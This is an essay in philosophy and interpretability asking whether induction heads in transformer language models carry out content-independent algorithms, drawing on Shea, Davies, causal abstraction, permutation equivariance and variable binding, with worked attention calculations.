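The finding is now in doubt. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with 96 infants in four laboratories, using the original sounds and the same method, and found no difference in looking times. They also cite a meta-analysis in which Rabagliati and colleagues reported that the effect is less robust than researchers often assume and depends on the type of stimulus, such as whether the sounds are speech. That dependence is some evidence against the claim that infants learn a rule that applies to any item, although infants may simply pay more attention to speech. The design is valuable regardless of how infants perform, because it tests a pattern on symbols for which the learner can have no stored associations.

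### Renaming the symbols

If we replace "ga" with "wo" and "ti" with "fe", "ga ti ga" becomes "wo fe wo". The words have changed and the pattern has not. Permutation equivariance turns this idea into an exact condition on a model's predictions. Let $\pi$ be a renaming of the vocabulary that gives every token a new name and never gives two tokens the same one. Write $\pi x$ for the text $x$ with all its tokens renamed, and $\pi y$ for the renamed next token. A model is permutation equivariant if

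$$P(\pi y \mid \pi x) = P(y \mid x)$$

for every renaming, every text and every next token. Suppose that a model gives "sat" a probability of 0.9 after "cat sat mat cat". If we rename "cat" as "seven", "sat" as "blue" and "mat" as "lamp", it must give "blue" a probability of 0.9 after "seven blue lamp seven".

The equation holds for every renaming if it holds for every swap of two tokens, because any renaming is a series of such swaps. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 1.25 billion swaps, and the equation has to hold for each one on every possible text, so an experimenter can only test a sample.

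Shea's definition differs from this equation because it defines a kind of step by what makes the step right, whereas the equation relates inputs to outputs. His book discusses a related proposal by logicians that an operation is logical if it stays the same under any permutation of the objects under discussion. Shea notes some objections, including that "most" would count as a logical term, and he doesn't adopt the proposal as his own criterion.

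A model can fail the test even though it contains a content-independent procedure. Swapping "all" and "some" changes the right answer to the sparrow question, so a fair test has to keep such words unchanged. An ordinary language model should also fail as a whole, because it has learned facts about particular English words. For example, its stored association between "Barack" and "Obama" does not carry over to the renamed pair, even if the model also contains a component that copies all tokens equally well.

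Passing the test is not enough either. A device that receives the tokens A, B, A and has to answer B could copy the second token. It could also use a table with a separate entry for every ordered pair of tokens, or 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. The entry for "cat, sat" gives "sat", and the entry for "seven, blue" gives "blue". If every entry is correct, renaming the input always leads to an entry with the renamed answer, so the equation holds exactly. No test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the table from the copying device.

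A lookup table and a device that copies would differ in how they respond to interference and in what they need from training. Overwriting one table entry changes the answer for only that pair, while a fault in the copying step could affect every pair. Each table entry has to be learned, whereas a device that has learned to copy can handle pairs that never came up in training.

Shea's account sets two separate requirements for content-independence in the full sense. The system must apply the same procedure to many different data, and the reason the procedure is right must not depend on what those data are. In the table, the correct answers follow a common principle, because the second token is right for every pair. But the table does not apply one procedure, since each pair has its own entry. The dog-barks step does not even have a common principle.

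The size of such a table is a reason to doubt that a transformer contains one. The 2.5 billion entries are enough only if something else has already found the relevant pair in the text. A table that took five-token texts as input would need $50{,}000^5$ entries, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$. Shea takes a general form of this argument from Gallistel and King, who point out that a system of stored responses needs a response for every sequence it might encounter, and that the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

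The argument excludes a complete look-up table, but many possibilities lie between that and a single rule. A network might, for example, have separate associations for a few thousand groups of similar tokens. Shea notes, following Buckner, that a deep network as a whole does not work like a look-up table, because several later steps can use the result of one early step. A network can therefore reuse its parts extensively and still have many content-specific steps.

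### Which token it is, and what it means

Millière and Buckner say that an induction head's operation occurs whatever the "value (content)" of A. By content they mean which token A is. In Shea's examples, content is what a representation is about, such as dogs, barking or trains. The two uses can coincide when a representation is about a token. For example, if a vector represents the fact that the preceding token was "cat", its content in Shea's sense is that fact about the token, not anything about the animal.

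Different tokens can have much the same meaning, as "sofa" and "couch" do, and a single token such as "bank" can have several meanings. A mechanism that copied meanings might let an earlier "sofa" raise the probability of "couch" as much as that of "sofa". It could treat all meanings alike and still fail to repeat the exact word. The paraphrasing that Feucht and colleagues observed suggests that language models have a mechanism of this kind. Another mechanism, deep in the network, might respond differently to the same token "bank" depending on whether it meant a river bank or a savings bank, because the vector at that position would by then include information from the context.

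Evidence about one sense of content therefore doesn't settle the other. A head might work equally well on words of every meaning but badly on rare tokens, perhaps because training gave them poor embeddings. Its performance would then depend on which token it is given rather than on what the token means. Someone who accepts a bad argument because its conclusion is believable is influenced by meaning, and a test that used only nonsense words would miss that influence.

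A similar question about form and meaning arises for human reasoning. In *Concepts at the Interface*, a review with the same title as Shea's book, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2026) objects that formal reasoning requires symbols to be identifiable by some intrinsic feature, as strings of bits are in a computer. For Shea, however, two mental symbols express the same concept because both connect to the same persisting body of stored information. Shea suggested in reply that a symbol may keep one form within an episode of reasoning but not from one episode to the next, and Machery asks why it should not keep that form across episodes too. A language model avoids this difficulty at the input, because every token has a fixed place in the vocabulary and a fixed embedding. In later layers, it is less clear what counts as the same symbol.

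### A matter of degree

Shea thinks there is probably no sharp boundary between content-general steps and the rest. Steps vary in the range of representations they work on. The inference from "p and q" to "p" holds for any two statements. The inference from "every K so far has been P" to "the next K will be P" works for most ordinary descriptions, but not for all. For example, every coin examined so far was examined before midnight tonight, but it doesn't follow that a coin examined tomorrow will also have been examined before then. Children's approximate arithmetic on large groups of objects is narrower, because it applies only to quantities, though they can be quantities of anything. The calculations a desert ant uses to find its way home are correct only for angles and distances.

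A procedure can also work on a wide range of contents but work better on some than on others, as in the numerical example where one token had a lower match score than the rest. One can measure this departure from permutation equivariance by recording how far $P(\pi y \mid \pi x)$ differs from $P(y \mid x)$ over many renamings and texts. The largest differences matter as well as the average, because the average can hide a few large differences, as it can in the eigenvalue test.

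Working on a wide range of contents counts towards content-independence only if the same procedure handles them all. Adding entries to a lookup table extends its range, but a table for 40,000 tokens is no closer to a general rule than a table for 400.

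## When does a network carry out an algorithm?

A network's outputs can match a rule even when the network computes them in a different way. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of an image classifier that labels cats and dogs correctly. Its labels fit a rule based on ear shape (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs), but they fit a rule based on pupil shape (slitted for cats, round for dogs) equally well. Testing the classifier on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would show which rule fits better, but that rule would still describe only which labels the classifier gives, not how it produces them.

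In 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine challenged Noam Chomsky's explanation of speech by grammatical rules that people follow without being able to state them. Many sets of rules describe the same sentences equally well, and Quine asked how anyone could tell which set guides the speaker. The same question applies to induction heads, since one general rule and a long list of learned cases could produce the same behaviour.

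### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level is the task the system performs, the algorithmic level is how it represents information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level is the detail of how it is built. In a 2026 blog post, kripken illustrates the levels with a conventional chess engine. Its task is to choose good moves, and its implementation is computer code running on a processor. At the algorithmic level, one engine might look up memorised positions while another calculates several moves ahead. An opponent would want to know which method an engine uses, because one that calculates three moves ahead will miss a threat that takes four, while one with only memorised positions will blunder once a few odd moves lead to a position it hasn't memorised.

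Researchers agree that an induction head's task is to continue repeated patterns and that its implementation is a series of matrix multiplications. The dispute is about the algorithmic level between the two.

### One cause for many cases

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed that a system has tacit knowledge of a general rule if a single component "operates as a causal common factor" in producing all the outputs for a set of inputs that share a pattern with them. If a separate process produces each output, the system has only memorised a list. This standard is stricter than matching outputs, but it doesn't require the system to contain a written statement of the rule.

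Budding explains the difference with a small network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to prompts about tourist attractions. Suppose it handles a dozen sentences about the Eiffel Tower. If one component is responsible for all twelve answers, altering it should change them all, whereas if the network has memorised each sentence, altering one process should change only one answer. This offers a reply to Quine, because two systems with identical behaviour can respond differently to interventions.

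Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations would fail his standard. He required inputs of the same kind to share some physical property that activates the common component, but in these networks the activation pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that an exact match is unnecessary. Transformers give inputs with similar meanings similar vectors, and she thinks this is enough to send them through the same processing.

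Budding's evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited an MLP module in the language model GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model also gave the new answer when they paraphrased the question, and most of its answers about unrelated facts stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases or also changed other facts, and Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well. The method for locating a fact may therefore not find the component that stores it.

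The rule in this example concerns only the Eiffel Tower. The same cause may operate across many wordings, but the step from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" is content-specific in Shea's sense, since it is correct only because of where the tower stands. Davies's standard is relative to a pattern, so anyone who applies it has to specify the pattern. For induction heads, the pattern is that "A B ... A" is followed by B, for every A and B. Budding's appeal to similar meanings doesn't help here, because the same component has to handle both "cat" and "seven", which are not similar in meaning. The two tokens could instead share the subspace in which the previous-token head records them.

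The standard also depends on how finely one divides the network. If a model has one induction head, removing it will disrupt every repeated pattern, but deleting a lookup table would also stop every answer the table gives. Removing the whole component therefore can't distinguish an algorithm from a lookup table. To do that, an experimenter would have to damage only a small part of the head, such as one direction in its weights.

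### Causal abstraction, step by step

Davies asks whether there is a common cause, but an algorithm also has steps that depend on one another in a particular way. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define carrying out an algorithm in terms of causal abstraction. This relation holds when interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

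The method begins by writing the algorithm as a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from others. The induction procedure stores the previous token and then looks it up. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in which the last token has occurred once before, that is

$$P_j = x_{j-1}, \qquad y = x_j \ \text{ for the position } j \text{ where } P_j = x_n$$

The variable $P_j$ records at position $j$ which token came before it, and $y$ is the prediction. The experimenter then aligns each variable with part of the network. $P_j$ would correspond to the subspace at position $j$ where the previous-token head writes, and $y$ to the network's top prediction.

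Next comes an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a matching change to the algorithm. The experimenter patches the activations aligned with a variable from a second text into a run on the first, gives the same variable its value from the second text in the algorithm too, and checks that both produce the same output. Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

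Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm and $i$ an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

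The four-token vocabulary of the earlier worked example shows what a good swap looks like.

| Run | Text | Records at positions 2 to 5 | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | C A B D A | C, A, B, D | B |
| Second text | C B A C A | C, B, A, C | C |
| First text, with the second text's records at positions 3 and 4 | C A B D A | C, B, A, D | D |

After the swap, the record "A came before" is at position 4, where the first text has a D. The algorithm therefore outputs D, which it doesn't output for either text without the swap. The hand-built head passes this test. Its match score falls to 0 at position 3 and rises to 5 at position 4, so it puts 0.97 of its attention on D.

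Replacing the whole vectors at positions 3 and 4 would have copied the second text's C along with the record, and the output would have been C. That result would show only that the vectors contain something relevant to the answer. A network that stored "A then B" as one indivisible code would fail the more selective test, because no part of the vector would hold the record without the B.

Experimenters report the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. They must find the right subspaces to swap, because trained networks rarely keep a variable in a separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares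 the two results. No groups of neurons corresponded to those intermediate results, but rotating the coordinates of a layer revealed subspaces that did. Distributed alignment search learns such rotations from examples of swaps.

Swapping records can show that a network divides the job into recording and looking up, but even a perfect score can't show how the network does the looking up. In a causal model, each variable's function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, so a uniform comparison and a table with 50,000 entries count as the same function if they give the same results. To find out how the lookup works, an experimenter has to break that step into further variables and test those as well.

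Trained networks also tend to fit an algorithm only approximately. Suppose an induction head works for every token except D. Geiger and colleagues would say that, strictly, the head implements a different algorithm that includes the exception. They add that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for example because it predicts more, in which case the exception counts as an error. Their definition doesn't settle how many exceptions a network can make to a rule and still count as following it.

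### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation, because someone can always pair the system's states with the computation's. Many philosophers hoped that adding causal requirements would solve this problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem returns if the states can be paired using any invertible function, however complicated.

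The theorem assumes that the inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network solves the task. Each layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart and, for each possible output, have some state that leads to it. The network also needs enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task aligns perfectly with the network.

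If a layer's state identifies the input, a complex enough alignment can compute any of the algorithm's variables from it, whether or not the network does. If every output also has some state that produces it, the alignment can turn a changed variable into a state that gives the required answer. In effect, the alignment carries out the algorithm. Even an algorithm that numbers every possible text and looks up the answer by number would fit as well as the two-step induction procedure.

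Their experiments drop the assumption that the network can do the task. They used Pythia, a family of open language models. The model had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people, such as Juana and Kristi, gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a complicated non-linear alignment, the algorithm fitted models with random weights almost perfectly. It also fitted two small models that never learned the task, though less well after training than before.

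Two other results are more encouraging. Alignments limited to rotations and similar linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. A claim that a network follows an algorithm whatever A and B are has to be tested on new names in this way, because a high score on familiar ones would be poor evidence for it. But linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too had partly learned the task.

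### Several explanations of the same network

Even without strange alignments, many explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 successful alignments.

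The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that such training forces the network to use its neurons more efficiently.

Noise aside, XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few chances to detect a wrong algorithm. Copying from text has vastly more possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they think anyone who claims this has to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

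The dispute about induction heads doesn't require a unique explanation. Pointer arithmetic and the previous-token mechanism are different algorithms, but either could treat all tokens alike. It would be a problem if a content-specific algorithm fitted the network just as well as a content-independent one. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. This works if the rival explanations make the same predictions. Content-specific and content-independent algorithms may make different predictions when an unfamiliar token appears, so the pragmatic standard still requires choosing between them.

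### Generalisation as the deciding test

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their broad definition. An alignment of any complexity still gives an experimenter exact control over the network in principle, and they are willing to call that implementation in a minimal sense. They deny that it makes a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't tested, and an alignment contrived for the tested cases is little help with that.

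Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can say whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. Failure would suggest that the child's inner state represented sameness of facial expression, not sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used linear alignments to locate variables in language models. These variables helped predict how the models would behave on unusual versions of a task, where other methods could perform poorly.

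This seems the right answer for induction heads, because the claim is about tokens in general. But if nearly any network implements nearly any algorithm in the minimal sense, merely saying that an induction head "implements an algorithm" conveys almost no information. The claim worth arguing about is that the algorithm predicts what the head will do with tokens and texts that weren't used to find the alignment.

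The reply also leaves open which alignments to allow. Allowing only linear maps would exclude many contrived alignments, but it could exclude real mechanisms too. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. A search through linear subspaces would have missed this. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear variable of this kind, but they expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

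### Is the mechanism already known?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the idea that researchers don't yet know how these networks work. They argue that people designed and built the networks, and so know their structure, what they are for and what function they are trained to approximate. No one can predict everything a network will do, but they say the same is true of pendulums and databases, which experts understand perfectly well. In their view, "understanding" isn't a technical term in this debate, and talk of black boxes mystifies the technology to sell it. In passages that kripken quotes, they ask why understanding one artificial neuron shouldn't amount to understanding thousands, and say that what remains unknown is the data stored in the model.

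kripken replies that all this knowledge belongs to Marr's top and bottom levels. Training supplies examples of correct outputs without specifying how to produce them. Nor is a network just more of the same neuron. A single neuron performs roughly a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, whereas a large enough network can approximate any function and, if run in a loop, carry out any computation. As kripken concedes, these are results about what networks can do in principle. They explain why there is a question about which algorithm a network uses, but they don't show that a particular network uses an interesting one.

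Kripken's argument about induction heads is the stronger one. The same architecture allows heads that match every token and heads that match only the common ones, so someone who knows how to build a head still can't tell which kind training has produced. Millière and Buckner make the related point that a complete mathematical description of a whole model would be useless, on its own, for explaining why the model behaved as it did in a specific context.

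Guest and colleagues' complaint still helps correct talk of "hidden" algorithms, which can suggest that something exists in addition to the weights. Saying that a head carries out an algorithm means that a short description correctly predicts what its weights and activations do, even when someone changes them.

### Tests for an algorithmic claim

A convincing experiment on an induction head would begin with a written algorithm and a list of the outputs that each swap should produce. Some of those outputs should belong to neither original text, as D did in the example above, because a patch that only carries over the other text's answer could not produce them. The experimenter should fit the alignment on one set of tokens and test it on a different set, including rare ones. The same search for an alignment should fail on a randomly initialised network and on a trained one that can't do the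 task. If it succeeds on either, the algorithm probably comes from the alignment rather than the network.

Rival algorithms should be tested as carefully as the proposed one. One plausible rival is a lookup table with separate entries for common word pairs and none for other pairs. It may fit the network's behavior on ordinary phrases as well as the general rule does, so the most informative swaps put together tokens that rarely or never occurred together in training. Damaging a small part of the mechanism provides a separate check, because if the network uses a lookup table, the experimenter should be able to disable one pair and leave the others working.

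Some errors will remain even if the general rule is correct. Millière and Buckner point out that people's mistakes don't always show a lack of competence, since limits on memory or attention can cause them, and that the same may be true of language models. They also warn that this explanation needs independent evidence. For an induction head, text length could provide that evidence. Longer texts dilute attention, so a head that applies one rule to every token should get worse on all tokens at about the same rate as the text grows. If it fails on particular tokens much sooner than on others, uneven learning is a more likely explanation than limited capacity.

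## Do induction heads fit the definition?

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that induction heads meet Shea's definition because of how the circuit stores and uses the earlier token. Their argument has five steps:

1. An induction head does not rely on memorised statistics about which token tends to follow which. It works on patterns in the prompt, even if the prompt contains no familiar strings.
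2. When the text contains A followed by B, the previous-token head stores A in a dedicated subspace at B's position, whatever token A is.
3. At the next layer, the induction head reads that subspace much as a program reads a variable, so the circuit separates storing a value from using it.
4. A computation that applies the same procedure whatever its input and output represent is non-content-specific.
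5. The induction circuit is therefore non-content-specific, and it resembles the indirect addressing that lets classical systems bind variables.

They hedge the comparisons with classical systems. The subspace operates "rather like" a variable, and the circuit is "somewhat analogous" to indirect addressing.

The claim about memorised statistics has the best support, because Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, where memorised pairs don't help. But Millière and Buckner also say that the head attends to whichever earlier token is most similar to the current one. They suggest that after "the cat sat on the mat. The dog", the head can raise the probability of "sat" even if "dog" never appeared next to "sat" in training. In the earlier five-token example, a match score of 4 between "dog" and a recorded "cat" would put 0.93 of the attention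 on "sat".

That prediction uses no memorised pair, but it uses a learned similarity between two particular words. It is right only if dogs tend to do what cats do, so it is much like Shea's step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks". The argument for content-independence is therefore stronger for exact matches than for approximate ones, even when the same head produces both.

### Memory and addresses

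A computer's memory consists of numbered locations. With direct addressing, an instruction gives the location of the data, for example "fetch the number in location 7". With indirect addressing, location 7 holds the address of the data. If it contains 42, the computer fetches the data in location 42. Programmers call the stored 42 a pointer. Changing it to 43 makes the same instruction fetch different data, so one instruction can fetch any item in memory.

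Gallistel and King argue in *Memory and the Computational Brain* that human and animal cognition depends on an addressable memory that is separate from processing. Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021), in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition?*, summarise this separation as a requirement that the system can read stored information back unaltered. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, illustrates the need for such a memory with dead reckoning, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding each new movement to the sum of its earlier ones. The animal has to keep that sum in a form it can add to. If the sum shrank over time, an animal sitting still would represent itself as getting closer to home.

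Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Memory*, gives two reasons why the connection strengths in a neural network can't do this job. First, many features of an experience, such as the loudness of a sound and how often it came before food, combine to set a single strength, and no later process can separate them. Second, a receiving neuron gets only the products $w_1S_1, w_2S_2, \dots$ of each strength $w$ and the incoming signal $S$, and it can't recover $w$ without knowing $S$.

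An induction circuit avoids both problems because it keeps A in an activation at B's position, not in its weights. Attention then compares two activations, the query from the current token and the key from the stored record, and the weights determine how. The record also doesn't fade, because in a model that attends only to earlier positions, later tokens cannot change the vector at B's position. A longer text only makes the record harder to retrieve, because attention is spread over more positions. Within a single text, then, the circuit has much of the separation between memory and processing that Gallistel and King wanted.

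The comparison with addressing fits less well. Gallistel (2017), in *The Coding Question*, distinguishes memory searched by location, as in most computers, from memory searched by supplying part of the stored content. An induction head searches in the second way, because it retrieves B by supplying A, which is part of what B's position holds. The pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2 is much closer to indirect addressing, because it finds B by its position. Millière and Buckner's comparison therefore suits that mechanism better than the one they describe.

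Retrieving by similarity doesn't count against content-independence, since Shea's main example of content-independence in AI, the network with a separate memory store, also does this. Nagle and colleagues doubt that animals need addressable memory. They used a correlation matrix memory, a grid of connections that links input patterns to output patterns, to model how scrub jays choose among their food stores. It retrieves patterns perfectly if they are orthogonal, meaning they don't overlap, and otherwise blends them. Nagle and colleagues consider the blending useful for approximate matching. In an induction head, though, it could cause tokens to be treated unequally, since some overlap with others more than most do.

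Gallistel and King also called variable binding an unsolved problem for neural networks, because neuroscientists had found no plausible mechanism for an addressable memory. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a review of their book, replies that digital computers are a specialised kind of neural network and bind variables. That is a fair reply to the claim that networks can't have variables, but it doesn't show whether training produces them.

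### Is the subspace a variable?

The subspace is a variable only if the components that read it handle each of its possible values in the same way. It isn't enough that the circuit stores A "whatever A is", because every activation in a network varies with the input, and a subspace can hold any vector written to it.

In an induction circuit, the previous-token head writes a record that the induction head reads, so their weights must encode tokens compatibly. The previous-token head turns "cat" into one vector and "seven" into another, and the induction head's query for each token must match that token's vector. The circuit could therefore work for "cat" but fail for "seven". The best test is the swap in the four-token example, where moving the record "A came before" to another position changed the prediction to the token at that position. If such swaps work for tokens that were not used to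 find the subspace, "variable" is a reasonable description.

Even then, the subspace differs from a variable in a program. Consider the text A B A C A. A program that stored what last followed each token would first store B for A, then overwrite it with C, and finally predict C. The idealised induction head can't overwrite anything. It finds one record of A at B's position and another at C's. With a match score of 5 for each, both positions get the same attention:

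$$\frac{e^5}{2e^5 + 3} = \frac{148.4}{299.8} \approx 0.495$$

The head therefore raises the logits of B and C equally. A trained head might favour the more recent match, but it would need information about position to do so.

The circuit also uses the stored A only to compare it with the current token, whereas a program can compare a variable's value, print it or pass it to another procedure. These differences weaken the analogy with classical programs more than the case for content-independence, which doesn't require variables.

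### One rule or thousands of entries?

If the matching matrix $M$ is a multiple of the identity, one could describe the head as following a single rule, "match every token with itself", or as having 50,000 separate entries, such as one that matches "cat" with "cat" and another that matches "seven" with "seven". *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) illustrates the difference with a system that recognises only two inputs, *a* and *b*. The rule "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*" refers to particular inputs, unlike "map any input to itself". Both rules produce the same outputs, so any difference between them must be in the mechanism.

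The structure of $M$ favours the single rule. As the earlier formula showed, $M$ is a product of several matrices, which we can group as

$$M = W_E^\top Z\, W_E, \qquad Z = W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$$

The rows and columns of $Z$ correspond to dimensions of the residual stream, not to particular tokens, and the same $Z$ applies to every token. Whatever is specific to a token is in its embedding, a column of $W_E$. The 50,000 diagonal entries of $M$ come from applying one comparison to 50,000 embeddings.

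Tokens also have to share a head's few dimensions. If a head with 64 dimensions assigned each of 50,000 tokens to a single direction, about 780 tokens would share each direction, and the head could not easily distinguish them. It has to represent each token by a combination of directions, most of which also help represent many other tokens. Damaging one direction in $Z$ should therefore affect many tokens at once, as Davies's common-cause criterion requires. Changing the embedding of "cat" would mainly affect "cat", but it would do so for every possible continuation, whereas deleting a table entry for "cat sat" would affect only that continuation.

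Using the same $Z$ for every token doesn't guarantee equal performance across tokens. Suppose $Z$ multiplies by 5 and most embeddings have length 1, so that a token's match score with itself is 5. If D's embedding is half as long, its score is $5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$, because the embedding enters the formula twice. In the five-token example, attention to the correct position would fall from 0.97 to 0.47. Most transformers rescale vectors before each head, which would correct this fault, but embeddings can also point in directions for which $Z$ works poorly. An uneven $M$ can therefore result from a single procedure applied to uneven inputs.

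Copying depends more on token-by-token learning than matching does. Matching compares A with A, so both sides start from the same embedding, whereas copying has to get from B's embedding to B's row of the unembedding matrix. In models that keep the two tables separate, training has to align the two vectors for every token, and no general rule in the head could work out where an untrained token's unembedding lies. Some models avoid this problem by using one table for both. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues describe reproducing a token in the output as a mapping that a model learns separately for each token, which is at least partly right for models with separate tables. However, those per-token entries are in the vocabulary tables, which the whole model uses, and the head adds one step between the tables that is the same for every token.

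This applies to each head separately, and a model may have several induction heads. If one matched names and another punctuation, each would be a common cause for only its own group of tokens. The model would then have a few broad rules instead of one general rule.

### Rare names and "the"

Shea's definition also concerns why a step is right. Ignoring capitals, the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" contains "the" three times, followed by "cat", "mat" and "cat" again. A head that always copied whatever followed the last "the" would predict "cat" and then "mat", and be wrong both times. It would do much better with a rare name, because once a story has mentioned Barack Levy, the next "Barack" is very likely to be followed by "Levy" too. The same step is therefore much more reliable for some tokens than for others.

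Whether this counts against content-independence depends on what the head's output represents. If it represents that B followed A earlier in the text, it is true whenever the lookup is correct, whatever A is, including "the". Millière and Buckner interpret the output as a prediction that B will come next, which fits better with how the network uses it, since the output directly raises B's logit. The reliability of that prediction depends on A. The step then resembles the inference from "every K so far has been P" to "the next K will be P", which Shea counts as general over a wide but limited range.

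It still differs from the dog-barks step. If we replace "Barack" with another rare name, the prediction is about as reliable as before, because writers tend to repeat whatever names they use.

Training actually gives a model a reason to treat tokens differently. Suppose the rest of the model gives B a probability of 0.01, but B will in fact follow a repeated name 90 per cent of the time. To make the prediction accurate, the head should raise B's logit by

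$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 6.8$$

If B follows a repeated "the" only 5 per cent of the time, the right increase is about 1.7. These figures are invented, but no single increase could suit both cases. Either the head has to respond less strongly after "the", or other components have to compensate.

Weak copying after "the" might therefore come from a general lookup combined with learned confidence in each token. In Shea's terms, the lookup would be content-independent and the confidence content-specific. An experimenter could distinguish this from poor learning by checking whether copying is weakest after tokens for which what followed last time poorly predicts what comes next. If copying is instead weakest after tokens that were rare in training, poor learning is the more likely explanation.

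### Fuzzy variable binding

Variables solve a problem that arises when a network combines several pieces of information in one vector. If it represents a red triangle and a blue square by adding up vectors for the two colours and the two shapes, a blue triangle and a red square will give the same total. *The Unstoppable Rise of Computational Linguistics in Deep Learning* (2020) shows how logical notation avoids this:

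$$red(x) \wedge triangle(x) \wedge blue(y) \wedge square(y)$$

The variable $x$ links "red" to "triangle", and $y$ links "blue" to "square".

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, suggests that attention does something similar. He compares it to vector symbolic architectures, which are methods of storing symbolic structures in vectors. They use an operation written $\otimes$ to bind each role $r$ to the item that fills it, $f$, and then add up the pairs:

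$$s = r_1 \otimes f_1 + r_2 \otimes f_2$$

Given $s$ and the role $r_1$, a reverse operation approximately recovers $f_1$. In Dhayalkar's account of attention, the keys act as roles and the value vectors as fillers, and a query retrieves the fillers whose roles match it best. On this account, the role at B's position in an induction head is "comes after A", and the filler is B. Roles in role-filler systems are often grammatical, such as subject and object, but in an induction head any token in the text can supply one.

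Attention retrieves a weighted mixture. At the last A in the text A B A C A, for example, an induction head can retrieve a mixture of B and C. Dhayalkar expects the comparison to work best when the keys are nearly orthogonal and attention falls on only a few positions, and to fail when heads serve several functions or attention spreads widely. His paper is a conceptual synthesis that identifies conditions to check in an induction head, but it isn't evidence that trained heads meet them.

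Martin and Doumas (2019) argue in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* that binding role and filler vectors by multiplying them, a popular method, violates the independence of variables and values, while human behaviour does not. They support this with a simulation and two behavioural experiments. Their objection doesn't apply to the idealised induction circuit, because the circuit adds the record of A to B's embedding, and that record is the same vector whether the token after A is B or C. In a full model, an MLP between the two heads could mix the record with the embedding and remove that independence.

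In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Millière rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. He argues that neural networks can perform content-independent computations on structured representations without merely implementing a classical machine. On his account, attention lets transformers combine vectors through "fuzzy variable binding", whereas classical systems join discrete symbols.

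The fuzziness could be in the retrieval or in the matching. A head that returns a blend of B and C may still treat every token alike, so blended retrieval is compatible with content-independence. Matching "dog" with "cat" is harder to reconcile with it, because the match depends on a learned similarity between those two tokens. Anyone who defends fuzzy binding as content-independent has to distinguish these two cases.

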